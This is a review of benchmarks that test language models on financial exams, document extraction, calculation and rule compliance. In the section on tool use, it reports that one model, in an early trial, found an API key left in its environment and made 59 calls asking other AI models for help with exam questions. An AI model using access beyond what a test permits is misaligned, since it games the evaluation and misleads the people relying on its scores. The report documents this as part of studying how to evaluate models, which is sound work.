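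Because the exams have equal weight, one Nissho bookkeeping item counts for about 0.7 points overall and one public accountant item for less than 0.2. Fable 5's 2.2-point lead over Astra equals about three bookkeeping items. Its 12-point lead over Kimi is much more reliable, although two fifths of it comes from the 40 tax items.

Missing knowledge was the most common reason for failure, and pure arithmetic errors were rare. The models therefore scored much higher with web access and a terminal for running programs. GLM 5.3 Flash rose from 57.7% to 87.6%. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best proprietary one shrank from 12.4 points to 4.4, and Astra took the lead. The models' ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.87), perhaps because models with more knowledge of the field are better at choosing what to look up.

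Tools also make an exam harder to supervise. Sugiura and colleagues banned answer keys. Under their main setup, they gave no credit for 8 of 11,556 attempts because an answer appeared in search results and the model's answer matched it. In an early trial, which they left out of the results, they accidentally omitted an image from a tax question and left a key to other AI models in the working environment. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the key and made 59 calls, many of them requests to other models for help with the problem.

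### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, can raise a score without improving the model's performance on new questions. Exam questions are especially exposed because mock papers circulate freely online. Stanishevskii and colleagues took their questions from public websites and teaching materials, did not fully record the sources, and accept that some questions may be in the models' training data.

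There is less evidence that memorization has inflated scores on financial exams. Chen, Lin and Xu (2026) made the most direct check with *INS-ActBench*, a set of 12,050 questions from 16 actuarial associations. They compared scores on questions that were more and less exposed online, asked models to reconstruct the original answer options, and tested them on recently released questions. They found no clear sign that memorization explained the high scores. These checks could miss subtler effects, since a model may have learned an answer without being able to reproduce the options.

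Results from JFinBench also suggest that strong models can do well on exams they haven't seen. Fable 5 and Astra scored at least 96% on five exams held after their reported knowledge cutoffs. Some doubt remains because developers report cutoffs for only three of the 12 models and may add later data in the final stages of training. Astra came out in September, after all six exams, but Fable 5 came out in June, so the August tax exam can't have been in its original training data. Fable 5 scored lowest on that exam, but so did Astra, so the essay format is a more likely reason than contamination of the other exams.

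One remedy is to use items newer than the training data. This takes fairly little work for exams: checking the JFinBench items took a person about two hours per exam. But scores from different years are hard to compare, because next year's exam may be easier or harder. GPT-4o scored 46.2% on the written part of CFA Level III in earlier work with 2024 mock exams, and 66.7% when Patel and colleagues used 2025 ones. They attribute the difference to the new questions and a newer version of the model, and the two effects can't be separated. Running old models on each new exam solves this, but only while those models remain available. New exams also tend to resemble old ones, so even recent questions may not be entirely new to a model.

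The other remedy is to keep the test private. Nie and colleagues withhold the answers to CFinBench's test questions and release a smaller validation set, on which models score almost the same as on the test set. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) uses mock exams from behind a commercial provider's paywall because official Level III questions from after 2018 are not public. A paywall protects the questions less than secrecy does, since any customer can repost them.

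Keeping test questions and answers private makes results harder to check. Patel and colleagues could not exactly repeat the first CFA tests of ChatGPT because the original researchers had never disclosed their questions. Outsiders also can't look for mistakes in a secret answer key. Questions are no longer entirely private once a tester sends them to a model on the developer's servers.

New questions seem better for ranking this year's models, because anyone can inspect them afterwards. A private set of questions is more useful for tracking progress over several years, provided that someone independent of the developers holds it.

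### From passing an exam to doing the job

Patel and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that reasoning models already have more expertise than junior and mid-level analysts need. Examiners designed the CFA exams for people, and a person who passes Level II can almost certainly use a spreadsheet, follow a client's instructions over several weeks and notice when a page is missing from a report. Examiners don't need to test these abilities because people who have the knowledge usually have them too, but a model may have the knowledge without them.

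For INS-ActBench, Chen and colleagues gave five people with actuarial training 100 questions each on knowledge, on long business cases and on practical work with spreadsheets and code. The best models beat the people on knowledge, but the models' scores fell sharply on cases and practical work, where the people were more consistent. However, the people had Excel, statistical software and electronic textbooks, while the models received each spreadsheet as text and had to write code to fill it in. Giving the models better tools might close part of the gap.

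FIRE allows a comparison of exam results and applied work across 14 models, because Zhang and colleagues also wrote 3,000 questions based on business situations in banking, insurance and other sectors. Twelve of the models scored lower on these than on the exams, but the drop means little because the two parts used different marking methods. The rankings are more informative, and they were similar on both parts, with a rank correlation of about 0.78. Exam results therefore give some indication of how well a model does applied work. But GPT-5.2 ranked tenth on the exams and second on the business questions, so a firm that shortlisted the top five models by exam score would have missed it.

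Low scores need the same caution. Judged by its score without tools, GLM 5.3 Flash would seem unfit for almost any work in Japanese finance, yet it answered most of the questions correctly when it could look up the law. The score with tools is more useful to a firm that plans to give its model a search tool, but it doesn't show whether the model can apply a formula it knows to a company's actual accounts.

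## Tests of extracting information from financial documents

To apply a formula to a company's accounts, a model first has to find the right figures in them. Tests of this skill range in difficulty from picking names out of a sentence to combining facts across several companies' filings or several years of one company's filings.

### Names, relations and causes

FiNER-ORD, one of the simpler datasets, tests whether a model can list the people, organizations and places named in financial news. FinBen (Xie et al., 2024) reports F1 scores of 0.77 for GPT-4, 0.28 for ChatGPT and 0.14 for Gemini.

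In relation extraction, the model also has to identify how two things are connected, for example that a company manufactures a product. On FinRED, a dataset of such relations in news and earnings calls, GPT-4 scored 0.02 and the other 11 models scored 0.00. Each answer consists of two names and the relation between them. If GPT-4 had got each of these three parts right 77% of the time, independently, it would have got all three right about 46% of the time, so the harder task explains only some of the fall. The required output format, or a length limit that cut replies short, may explain much of the rest.

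FinBen has two tests of cause and effect, but none of event extraction as such. GPT-4 scored 0.81 at deciding whether a sentence describes a cause, but 0.01 at copying out the words that give the cause and the words that give the effect. It seems unlikely that a model could recognize causal sentences this well and almost never find the cause. When Peng and colleagues tested the newer GPT-4o in 2025, it scored 88% on recognizing causal sentences but still only 3% on FinRED.

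All 12 models tested in FinBen scored 0.00 on FNXL, in which a model labels figures with accounting concepts. *FinTagging* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that an older and much smaller system, trained for this kind of labeling, reached an F1 of about 0.76 on the same dataset. The zeros therefore show that general models could not do the task from a prompt alone in 2024, but they are poor evidence of how well those models could read a financial sentence.

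### XBRL, the labels on reported figures

The concepts in FNXL come from XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a standard for attaching machine-readable labels to the figures in company reports. XBRL dates from 1999, and 65 countries have adopted it. If a table in an American online annual report contains the figure "3,145", software can use the labels to identify which accounting concept the figure belongs to, what period it covers, and whether it is in dollars or millions of dollars.

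US companies take most of these labels from the US-GAAP taxonomy, an official dictionary of accounting concepts. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, publishes a new version each year. The taxonomy gives each concept a name, a definition and a type of value, and records which concepts add up to which others (*Herculean*, 2026). In an example from *FinAuditing* (2025), the entry for revenue links to cost of revenue and gross profit.

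The version in FinTagging has 17,688 concepts, many of them nearly identical. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) gives the examples of "InterestExpense" and "InterestExpenseDebt", and of three separate concepts for the amount of a debt. For instance, a company might owe $500 million on a bond that has a market value of $480 million and appears on the balance sheet at $495 million. These are the face amount, the fair value and the carrying amount, and each needs its own label even if all three appear in one sentence.

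XBRL is convenient for benchmark makers because companies have already labeled their own figures, and those labels serve as an answer key. The labels contain some errors, since the work is still largely manual.

### Finding a figure and choosing its concept

Wang and colleagues split the labeling task into two parts. In the first, the model reads a sentence or table from one of 142 annual reports, lists every figure that needs a label, and assigns each figure one of five types, such as an amount of money or a percentage. Its score is an F1 over these pairs of figure and type. About 43% of the sentences and tables contain nothing to label, so a model that lists every number will lose points.

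In the second half, the model receives a figure, its type and the surrounding text. A search program picks the 200 concepts whose descriptions are most similar to this input, and the model chooses one. The score is the share of figures for which the model chooses the right concept.

| Model | Finding figures: precision | Recall | F1 | Choosing the concept: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
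| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 18.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 12.8% |
| Fino1-8B (trained for finance) | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 8.1% |

The low scores in the last column are partly due to the search program. It included the right concept among its 200 candidates for only about a third of the figures (over 65% of those in sentences and under 30% of those in tables). DeepSeek-V3 therefore chose correctly in more than half of the cases where the right concept was among the candidates.

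Better search alone would not have helped much, though. When Wang and colleagues made sure that the right concept was on the list, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose only to 21.4%. If both runs used the same figures, the model chose the right concept for about 4% of the figures on which the search had failed. One possible reason is that the model and the search program both had too little context. The input for each figure averages about 60 tokens, which could easily leave out a column heading or table title.

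With both halves combined, DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 0.12 when every figure counted equally, and SEC-BERT, a small older model fine-tuned for labeling, had 0.18. When every concept counted equally, however rare, DeepSeek-V3 did better, with 0.07 to SEC-BERT's 0.02, because SEC-BERT had mostly learned the common labels. That might be enough for a firm that only wants revenue and net income, but not for one that has to label a whole report.

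These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the best current ones would probably score higher, but telling similar labels apart is still difficult. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose *XBRLTagRec* also searches for candidate labels and then has a language model choose one, describe this as a weakness of existing methods.

### Eleven labels instead of thousands

Current models do far better when the list of labels is short. *FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 models on 483 passages from the section of the annual report in which managers explain the year's results. The model must match each passage to one of 11 accounting relationships, such as tax, dividends or interest expense. An answer is right if it is among those that three accounting experts accepted for the passage.

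Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 92.8%. The four best models were within three passages of each other, so their order means little. The best open-weight models, two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters, scored 84.1%. They did nearly as well as the leading models on passages about income and expenses but scored 14 points lower on passages about cash flows. Mehra and colleagues suggest that varied wording may be one cause. For example, one company may call a payment to shareholders a dividend while another calls it a distribution. They tested only open-weight models with fewer than 36 billion parameters, so larger ones might narrow the gap.

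The passages were probably easier than average, because Mehra and colleagues chose them from passages that every model in an earlier stage had selected. In that stage, models searched the text for passages about any of the 11 relationships. Nobody had marked all the relevant passages by hand, so the researchers could only measure how much the models agreed with each other.

The models agreed little on which passages to extract. From the same 300 filings, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite returned 4,061 passages and Claude Sonnet 5 returned 14,802. Ministral 3 14B found 78% of Gemini's passages, but it returned nearly 20,000 in all, so the shared passages made up only 15% of everything the two models found. Either Gemini missed a great deal or Ministral returned a lot of irrelevant text, and these figures aren't enough to tell which. FinGREAT is good evidence that models can classify a passage once they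 have it, but it doesn't establish how reliably they find relevant passages.

### Questions about whole filings

FinanceBench (2023) was an early attempt to test models on questions about real filings rather than short excerpts. It has more than 10,000 questions with reference answers. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) describes its focus as finding information in long documents, reading tables and reasoning with numbers. GPT-4-Turbo's results were mixed and depended on how it received the text.

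Those results are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the questions. *FinVerify* (November 2026) uses a subset called FinanceBench-67 to test whether AI systems can spot wrong answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 generated the answers, which were labelled by comparing their numbers with the reference text, and people settled some of the cases. Because this test measures how well systems check answers, its results can't be compared with GPT-4-Turbo's score.

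Fin-RATE (Jiang et al., February 2026) draws on 2,472 filings by 43 companies and has 2,500 questions of each of three types. The first type concerns a passage from a single filing, the second compares companies in the same sector in the same year, and the third follows one company over several years. In the main test, the model receives a question and the passages needed to answer it, and writes a free-form answer. The score is the share of answers that language models acting as judges rate fully correct.

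| | Within one filing | Across companies | Across years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 92.4% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 28.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Fin-R1 (trained for finance) | 57.5% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 28.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |

On average, models scored 18.6 points lower on questions comparing companies than on questions about a single filing, and 14.4 points lower on questions comparing years. The abstract gives these two figures the other way round. Fin-R1 did best on single filings but fell almost to zero on comparisons between companies. Jiang and colleagues think that training on single documents teaches models like Fin-R1 to fill gaps with familiar financial patterns, which works badly when the answer depends on how two companies differ.

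On questions comparing companies, models often drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support, or mixed the companies up. One answer credited the water company Cadiz with another company's improvement in liquidity, when Cadiz's own cash position had worsened. On questions comparing years, misunderstanding the question accounted for 35% of the errors. Models often summarized each year separately when the question was about the trend. Other answers assigned figures to the wrong year. One swapped the 70% and 65% shares of revenue for two successive years.

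Some of the drop probably has little to do with making comparisons. A cross-company question comes with 5.6 passages on average, or about 15,000 words, compared with about 2,600 for a question on one filing. DeepSeek-V3 gave only one empty or off-topic answer across the 2,500 questions on single filings, but 1,517 across the cross-company questions. Its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave only 200. These failures look more like trouble with long inputs than an inability to compare two companies. The human experts also scored about 10 points lower on the cross-company questions, so the questions or the marking must be somewhat harder too.

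GPT-5 with web search did no worse on comparisons than on single filings, although GPT-5 was also the main judge of both types of comparison. GPT-4.1's drop was also much smaller than the average model's, so the gap will probably shrink further as models improve.

### Tables in page images

All of these tests supply the filing as text, but many financial documents exist only as scans or PDF files. The first version of MultiFinBen, by Peng and colleagues, included a test of reading page images, with 7,961 items in English and 13,845 in Spanish. The model is given an image of one page and has to reproduce it as HTML, the code behind web pages, with its headings and tables intact. The score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words the output shares with the reference.

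In a test by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 79 out of 100 for transcribing pages of financial documents in Spanish and 21 in English. The gap is probably due to the reference texts used for scoring rather than to GPT-4o reading Spanish better. The English pages should be easy to read, because Peng and colleagues made most of them from the web versions of US filings instead of using scans. But a program chose the English reference texts by matching each page to the most similar piece of the filing's HTML, and a perfect transcription could lose marks if that piece covered only part of the page. For Spanish, the reference text came from running text-recognition software on the page itself.

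ROUGE-1 also ignores the order of words. If a model swaps the columns for 2024 and 2025, every figure is under the wrong year, but the score doesn't change because the words and numbers are the same. TableBench, another part of MultiFinBen, is a better test of table reading. It counts correct answers to 450 questions about images of tables. Qwen2.5-Omni, a small open-weight model, got 75% of them right.

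### Three failures behind one score

A wrong answer about a filing can come from a search that missed the passage, a model that misread it, or a reply in an unusable format. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish these causes, though each needs a different fix.

Jiang and colleagues isolated the first failure by repeating part of Fin-RATE with a search program choosing the passages. They used 500 questions of each type and gave the model the top five results. GPT-5's best scores were 26% on questions within one filing, 11% across companies and 19% across years. GPT-5 with web search had scored about 43% on each type when given the right passages. The questions and setup were not identical, but the drop is too large for those differences to explain all of it.

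The search results were poor enough to account for most of the drop. For questions on one filing, even the best search method returned the right passage in its first ten results only 45% of the time. For cross-company questions, the first ten results contained fewer than half a relevant passage on average, when the questions needed between five and six. Matching exact words worked best for following one company over time, since years and accounting terms are easy to match, while matching by meaning worked better across companies, which describe similar things in different words. Simply combining the two methods gave worse results than using the better one alone, because their results barely overlapped.

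*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on misreading. It tested ten small open-weight models on 1,000 questions about recent US filings. The correct answers came from the companies' XBRL labels. For each question, the model was given three pages and had to return a number, its scale (such as millions), the page, and an exact quotation containing the number. For 125 questions, the figure was missing from the pages and the correct response was "not found". Software then rejected any answer whose quotation wasn't on the page or didn't contain the number.

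The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, got 82.7% of the answerable questions right. Across all ten models, accuracy was 79% for current figures in the main financial statements but only 46% for business segment results and 41% for numbers in running text. In total, 944 wrong answers to answerable questions passed every check. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, and 30% came from the right line but the wrong column or period.

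Qwen3.5-9B was asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the first nine months of 2025. It quoted the correct line, which has four figures, but answered −2,874 million instead of 3,145 million. An analyst who checked only that the quotation was real would have accepted this answer. Giving models a second try after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. On the second try, some models kept their wrong number and quoted a real line that contained it.

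The same experiment shows how a format failure can look like poor reading. When Nandula turned on Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 74.6%. The model reached the 8,192-token limit on 180 questions, and 88 of those replies contained no usable answer. On the answerable questions that it finished, it scored 85.1%, slightly above its 84.4% on the same questions without reasoning. The number of wrong answers that passed every check fell from 36 to 16, an improvement that a firm would miss if it looked only at the overall score.

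## Tests of financial calculation

Many of the measures that analysts use, such as growth rates and returns on assets, don't appear in a company's statements and have to be calculated. A model can fail at choosing the formula, picking the figures that go into it or doing the arithmetic.

### The parts of a calculation

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FinQA*, give an example from an annual report by Garmin, which makes navigation devices. The question is how the number of shares that vested (became fully the employees' own) changed from 2005 to 2006. The report's text gives only the total value of those shares, $8,249 in 2005 and $9,413 in 2006, apparently in thousands. A table gives the average value of an option, $9.48 and $20.01. The reference solution divides one by the other for each year and then subtracts:

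- 2006: 9,413 / 20.01 = 470.4
- 2005: 8,249 / 9.48 = 870.1
- Change: 470.4 − 870.1 = −399.7

A model that subtracts the total values is using the wrong formula and gets a rise of 1,164. If it uses the right formula but takes the option value for 2004, $7.28, from the next column, it gets −662.7. If its only mistake is to reverse the final subtraction, it gets a rise of about 400 instead of a fall.

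The reference formula is questionable because options usually vest some time after a company grants them, so the average value of options granted in 2006 is a poor guide to the value of those that vested that year. But the question specifies that average, so a model must use it to get the mark, even if an accountant would object.

In FinQA, unlike in most later tests, each reference answer comes with a short program, built from a set of ten permitted operations, that shows how to reach it. Chen and colleagues can therefore mark the method as well as the result. This matters because a wrong method can produce the right result. In one of their examples, the question was how much the total value of a company's unvested shares had changed in a year. There were 762 shares at the start and 713 at the end, worth $42 each on both dates. The system they tested compared only the numbers of shares,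 but because the price hadn't changed, it still got the correct answer, a fall of 6.4%. Marking the method can also lead to a valid solution being marked wrong, because a question may have several and the reference contains only one.

### FinQA, TAT-QA and ConvFinQA today

In 2021, Chen and colleagues' best system answered 61% of FinQA's test questions correctly, compared with 91% for financial professionals and 51% for online workers with no particular training. The system answered 68% of questions correctly when they needed one operation and 23% when they needed three or more. A version that produced the answer directly instead of writing a program was right 0.3% of the time.

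Those results are now out of date. Stanishevskii and colleagues tested 31 recent models on FinQA and on the related TAT-QA and ConvFinQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.7% on FinQA, 90.9% on ConvFinQA and 95.9% on TAT-QA. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, was less than two points behind on TAT-QA and about six behind on FinQA. TAT-QA is therefore no longer much use for separating good models from very good ones.

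Models appear to have more room to improve on FinQA, but probably in part because some of its reference answers are wrong and some of its questions are ambiguous. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, rechecked 795 FinQA questions in the version that BizBench uses. They corrected the reference answers for 55 and reworded 58 that were ambiguous, together about 14% of the total. In one ambiguous question, "the range of" some values could mean the lowest and highest values or the difference between them.

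On the original version, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.9%, slightly below the simpler DeepSeek-V3. On the corrected version, R1 scored 87.4%, two points above V3, even though Tang and colleagues had cut the permitted error from 1% to 0.2%. Changes to 14% of the questions cannot account for the whole 26-point rise. Much of the rest probably came from telling models which units, signs and percentage format to use.

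Much of a model's FinQA score can depend on whether the grader accepts answers written as percentages, because the reference answers are decimal fractions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of errors in financial question answering, reports that 58–61% of the FinQA answers it counted as correct matched the reference only after allowing for this difference in scale. Without that allowance, a score of 80% would fall to a little over 30%.

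Estimates of how many errors come from flaws in the benchmark vary. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviews 100 wrong answers to FinQA questions and attributes only 7 to the question or the reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong for 7% of all questions, as Tang and colleagues found, such cases should make up about a third of the errors of a model that scores 80%. The two reviews seem to use different criteria. In one case that the first review attributes to the model's logic, the model gave a signed difference and the reference answer gave the absolute difference, which another reviewer might have blamed on the question.

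### Harder problems

Tang and colleagues also wrote new problems, bringing the total to 2,238, of which they class 238 as hard. In one example, a hedge fund starts with $120 million and earns 35%, growing to $162 million. The manager takes 2% of the year-end value, or $3.24 million, leaving $158.76 million. The manager also takes 20% of whatever remains above $126 million, the fund's value at a 5% return. That is 20% of $32.76 million, or $6.55 million. The investor's net return is $32.21 million. Every number is in the question, so the difficulty is in applying the fees in the right order.

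The best result on the hard problems in 2025 was 89.1%, from OpenAI's o1 when it wrote a program for each one. When it worked in text it scored 81.1%. To see what still went wrong, Tang and colleagues examined 80 of DeepSeek-R1's failures, 40 of them on hard problems:

| Cause of failure | Easy problems | Hard problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misunderstood the problem | 35% | 20% |
| Wrong formula | 5% | 35% |
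| Wrong figure | 15% | 7.5% |
| Calculation error | 45% | 37.5% |

Wrong formulas become much more common as problems get harder. The "calculation" errors in the last row are more surprising, because computer programs did the arithmetic. Most of these errors must therefore involve rounding, units, signs or percentages. The sample has only 20 failures on easy problems, so the percentages in that column are rough.

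Scores on the hard problems have changed little since. In 2026 the consultancy AIMultiple tested more than 90 models on them, and its *Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance* gives Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max 88.2%. This is two problems fewer than o1 got right in 2025, although the test setups may differ. Models have improved so much in the meantime that rounding rules and the remaining errors in the reference answers seem more likely to be limiting scores than the difficulty of the problems.

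XFinBench, also from 2025, draws on graduate finance textbooks. The best model on its text questions was again o1, which scored 67.3% overall, against 79.8% for three experts working without books. Zhang and colleagues report that on calculation questions without a table, 34.2% of o1's answers matched the reference exactly and 62.0% came within 0.5% of it. Allowing the same margin raised the experts' score less, from 63.8% to 77.6%. The model often chose a sound method but rounded too early, and sometimes chose the wrong method. In one case it overlooked that holders can exercise an American option before it expires.

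When o1 wrote programs to answer XFinBench questions, its score within the 0.5% margin fell from 62.0% to 51.4%, partly because many of the programs didn't run. Access to code therefore doesn't guarantee better arithmetic, though o1 dates from 2024 and current models write far more reliable code.

### Whole statements instead of excerpts

All of these problems are short. Picking the right figures is much harder in a spreadsheet or a full set of accounts. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), a test on financial spreadsheets, includes one file that covers 152 companies held by eight funds. GPT-5.2 scored 80% across all the files but only 55% on that one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82% on it.

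FinIndices is the most thorough test of calculation on complete accounts. Tong, Zhang and colleagues built it from the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 829 Chinese listed companies (*Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, July 2026). The input averages about 16,000 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for FinQA. It often includes periods that the question doesn't need, and separate statements for the parent company and the whole group.

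Some items ask for one value, and others ask for a table of several measures over several periods. The tables have 7.75 values on average and up to 20. Each item comes in two versions, one with the formula in the prompt and one without.

Even with the formula, a model needs some accounting knowledge. One item requires the total capital invested in Fute Technology, and the formula excludes liabilities that don't bear interest. The balance sheet doesn't show which liabilities those are. Under Chinese conventions, "notes payable" usually means money owed to suppliers without interest, though the term sounds like a loan. A model that counts it as interest-bearing debt gets an answer almost 19% too high.

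### Twelve months that cross a year-end

Many items depend on time. Chinese companies' interim reports are cumulative, so a half-year report covers January to June and the next one covers January to September. An analyst who wants the latest full year of results in August has to assemble it from three figures. This is the trailing-twelve-months rule:

latest twelve months = this year to date + last full year − the same part of last year

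Suppose a company earned 1,150 last year, including 540 in the first half, and 620 in the first half of this year. It earned 1,150 − 540 = 610 in the second half of last year, so it earned 610 + 620 = 1,230 over the twelve months to the middle of this year.

The half-year report lists 620 and 540 in adjacent columns. A model that reads the wrong column and subtracts 620 instead of 540 gets 620 + 1,150 − 620 = 1,150. The mistake is easy to miss because 1,150 is a real figure from the accounts and about the right size.

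Tong and colleagues found a similar mistake in a real table. Gemini had to calculate how much the net assets of the company Tongdahai had grown since the same date a year earlier. The balance sheet gives figures for the current date and the start of the year, but the figure for a year earlier is in another report. Gemini used the start-of-year figure and answered −3.25% instead of −4.22%. Its arithmetic was correct, so the mistake could easily go unnoticed in a longer assignment.

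Some questions can't be answered from the material supplied. One is about the growth in Deshi Shares' operating cash flow in the fourth quarter of 2023, but the model is given only the annual report. Calculating it requires the nine-month figures for both years, so the correct response is that there isn't enough information. A model that compares the two annual totals instead will report growth of nearly 2,200%. Tong and colleagues give no separate score for these questions, although a firm would want to know how often a model invents an answer.

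### What the formula is worth

These are some of the results on the test split, which has 483 single-value items and 157 tables:

| Model | Single values, with formula | Single values, without | Tables, with formula | Tables, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.61% | 64.90% | 70.70% | 38.22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.46% | 65.79% | 65.61% | 38.85% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.53% | 58.18% | 72.82% | 33.97% |
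| GPT-5.5 | 77.29% | 60.91% | 66.88% | 34.18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.20% | 52.74% | 48.20% | 22.72% |
| Fin-R1 (trained for finance) | 10.87% | 4.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Gemini's 70.70% appears as 70.07% in the running text, apparently a misprint. Qwen3.7-Max comes from Alibaba, where Tong and colleagues work. Its two-point lead on tables with the formula amounts to about three tables, too few to mean much.

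Every model did worse without the formula. Tong and colleagues conclude that models lack the accounting knowledge to work out the measures, and some of the errors support this conclusion. When a prompt asked for RuiDi Drives' "net income from value changes", one model reported only the line for changes in fair value and left out investment income, which was much larger.

But removing the formula also removes the definition, and many financial measures have more than one. The FinIndices formula for turnover days, which show how long a company takes to sell its stock or collect its bills, assumes a 360-day year, while many analysts use 365 days. If a company turns over its stock six times a year, a 360-day year gives 60.0 days and a 365-day year gives 60.8, but only 60.0 is marked correct. In another case, a model divided a company's profit by its assets at the end of the period instead of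 its average assets over the period. Both methods are common, but the model's answer was 1.208% and the reference answer was 1.217%.

The breakdown by skill fits this explanation. Gemini got 111 of the 157 tables right with the formula and 60 without it. Of the 51 it lost, 35 were tables that combine an amount at one date, such as stock in a warehouse, with an amount over a period, such as sales. Averaging and day counts matter most for these measures. It lost none on the 17 tables that combine accounting knowledge with reasoning about time.

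Training can partly make up for missing formulas. Tong and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on 6,301 worked solutions from Gemini. Its score without formulas rose by 8.5 points on single values and 3.8 on tables, but it gained at most 2.4 points on general tests of Chinese finance. The model may have learned the benchmark's own definitions more than finance in general, though practice with long statements could also explain the difference.

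### One wrong cell

FinIndices gives credit for a table only if every value is correct, so a table with one wrong value scores the same as an empty one. If a model gets each cell right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get an eight-cell table entirely right about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). At 99% per cell, it will do so about 92% of the time.

Tong and colleagues argue instead that models score lower on tables because producing a large structured answer uses up their capacity to reason, so they take shortcuts. That may happen, but the scores don't show it. With the formula, Gemini got 79.61% of single values right and 70.70% of tables completely right. If every cell in an eight-cell table were as hard as a single-value item, and errors were independent, it would have got only about 16% of tables completely right.

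The nine-point fall from single values to tables is much smaller than the arithmetic alone might suggest, so the cells must be easier than the single-value items, or the errors must cluster, or both. Clustering is very likely, since a model that can calculate a ratio for one year can usually calculate it for the next.

Removing the formula lowers Gemini's score on whole tables from 70.70% to 38.22%. If errors in different cells are independent, these scores correspond to about 96% of cells right with the formula and 89% without it, so a drop of about seven points in cell accuracy is enough to produce a drop of about 32 points in table accuracy.

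The more direct evidence for lost reasoning is a set of paired cases in which Gemini calculated a measure, such as growth in net assets, correctly when asked for it alone but got the same kind of measure wrong when filling in a table. This evidence is weakened because the pairs involve different companies. Gemini was right about a company called Xinlaifu and wrong about Tongdahai, whose statements may have been harder to read. A fairer test would ask for each cell of one table separately, using the same statements, and compare the answers with those in the full table.

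At least one of the diagnoses also looks doubtful. A model gave 202.25% for the growth in Zhongzhou Special Materials' quarterly gross profit, when the reference answer was 58.49%. Tong and colleagues think it divided by a nine-month profit instead of a quarterly one, but a larger divisor would have made the growth smaller. The reference table gives 202.25% as the growth in operating profit for that quarter, one row above, so the model probably reported the wrong measure.

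All-or-nothing marking is reasonable when a table goes straight into a client's report, because one wrong figure can spoil the report. But if an analyst is going to check every cell anyway, a table with seven correct values out of eight saves a lot of work and still scores zero. Reporting the share of correct cells beside the share of correct tables would serve both uses.

The rule is also more lenient than it sounds. As Tong and colleagues define it, the marker checks that every reference value appears in the table but not where it appears, so swapping two columns doesn't lower the score, as with ROUGE-1.

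### Doubts about the reference answers

Scores on FinIndices differ widely between its training, development and test splits. With the formula, Gemini got 34.50% of tables right in a sample from the training split, 26.57% in the development split and 70.70% in the test split. Its scores on single values differed less, at 66.29% in the training sample and 79.61% in the test split. Other leading models show the same pattern, which Tong and colleagues don't explain.

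One possible cause is the quality of the reference answers. A program calculated them all, but Tong and colleagues describe an expert audit only for the test split. Three experts checked each of its original 684 items and corrected mistakes. All three agreed on 484 items and two agreed on another 171, and the remaining 29 were removed. If the other splits contain errors that an audit would have caught, all-or-nothing marking would magnify their effect too. If a random 9% of reference values were wrong, more than half of all eight-cell tables would contain at least one error, and a model that would score 71% against correct answers would score about 33%.

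This is only a possibility. The audit may also have made the test split easier by removing items that experts couldn't agree on, and the training sample may contain a different mix of questions.

One of the worked examples gives some reason for concern. It asks for Dongtian Micro's operating expenses over the trailing twelve months, which the formula defines as the sum of selling, administrative and financial expenses. These are 5,510,492, 39,066,876 and −5,392,502 yuan respectively. Their sum is 3,918.49 in units of ten thousand yuan, but the reference answer is 3,606.24, so a model that applied the supplied formula correctly would be marked wrong. The explanation mentions further "netting adjustments" but does not specify them.

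## Tests of compliance with financial rules

In benchmarks, "compliance" refers to four different abilities: knowing a rule, applying it to a case, spotting a breach in someone else's words or trades, and following the rules while doing a job. A model can have any one of these abilities without the next one on the list.

### One price limit, four tests

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ReguSim*, had models trade shares in a simulated market. One setting imitates mainland Chinese share trading and blocks any trade at a price more than 10% above or below the previous day's close. In one session, a share had closed at $102.30 and now stood at $118.10. A benchmark could turn this situation into four quite different items:

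| Ability | Item | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing the rule | How far may a share price move from the previous close? | 10% either way |
| Applying it | The share closed at $102.30. May an investor sell at $118.10? | No, the upper limit is $112.53 |
| Spotting a breach | A trader wants to sell 900 shares at $118.10 and gives reasons. Should the order go through? | No |
| Keeping to the rule | You hold 900 of these shares. Decide what to do next. | Anything the rules allow, such as waiting |

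A model that can state the limit may still fail the second item by measuring the rise from that morning's price. The third item is harder because, as with real orders, the model isn't told which of many rules the order might break. In the fourth, following the rule conflicts with the goal of making money.

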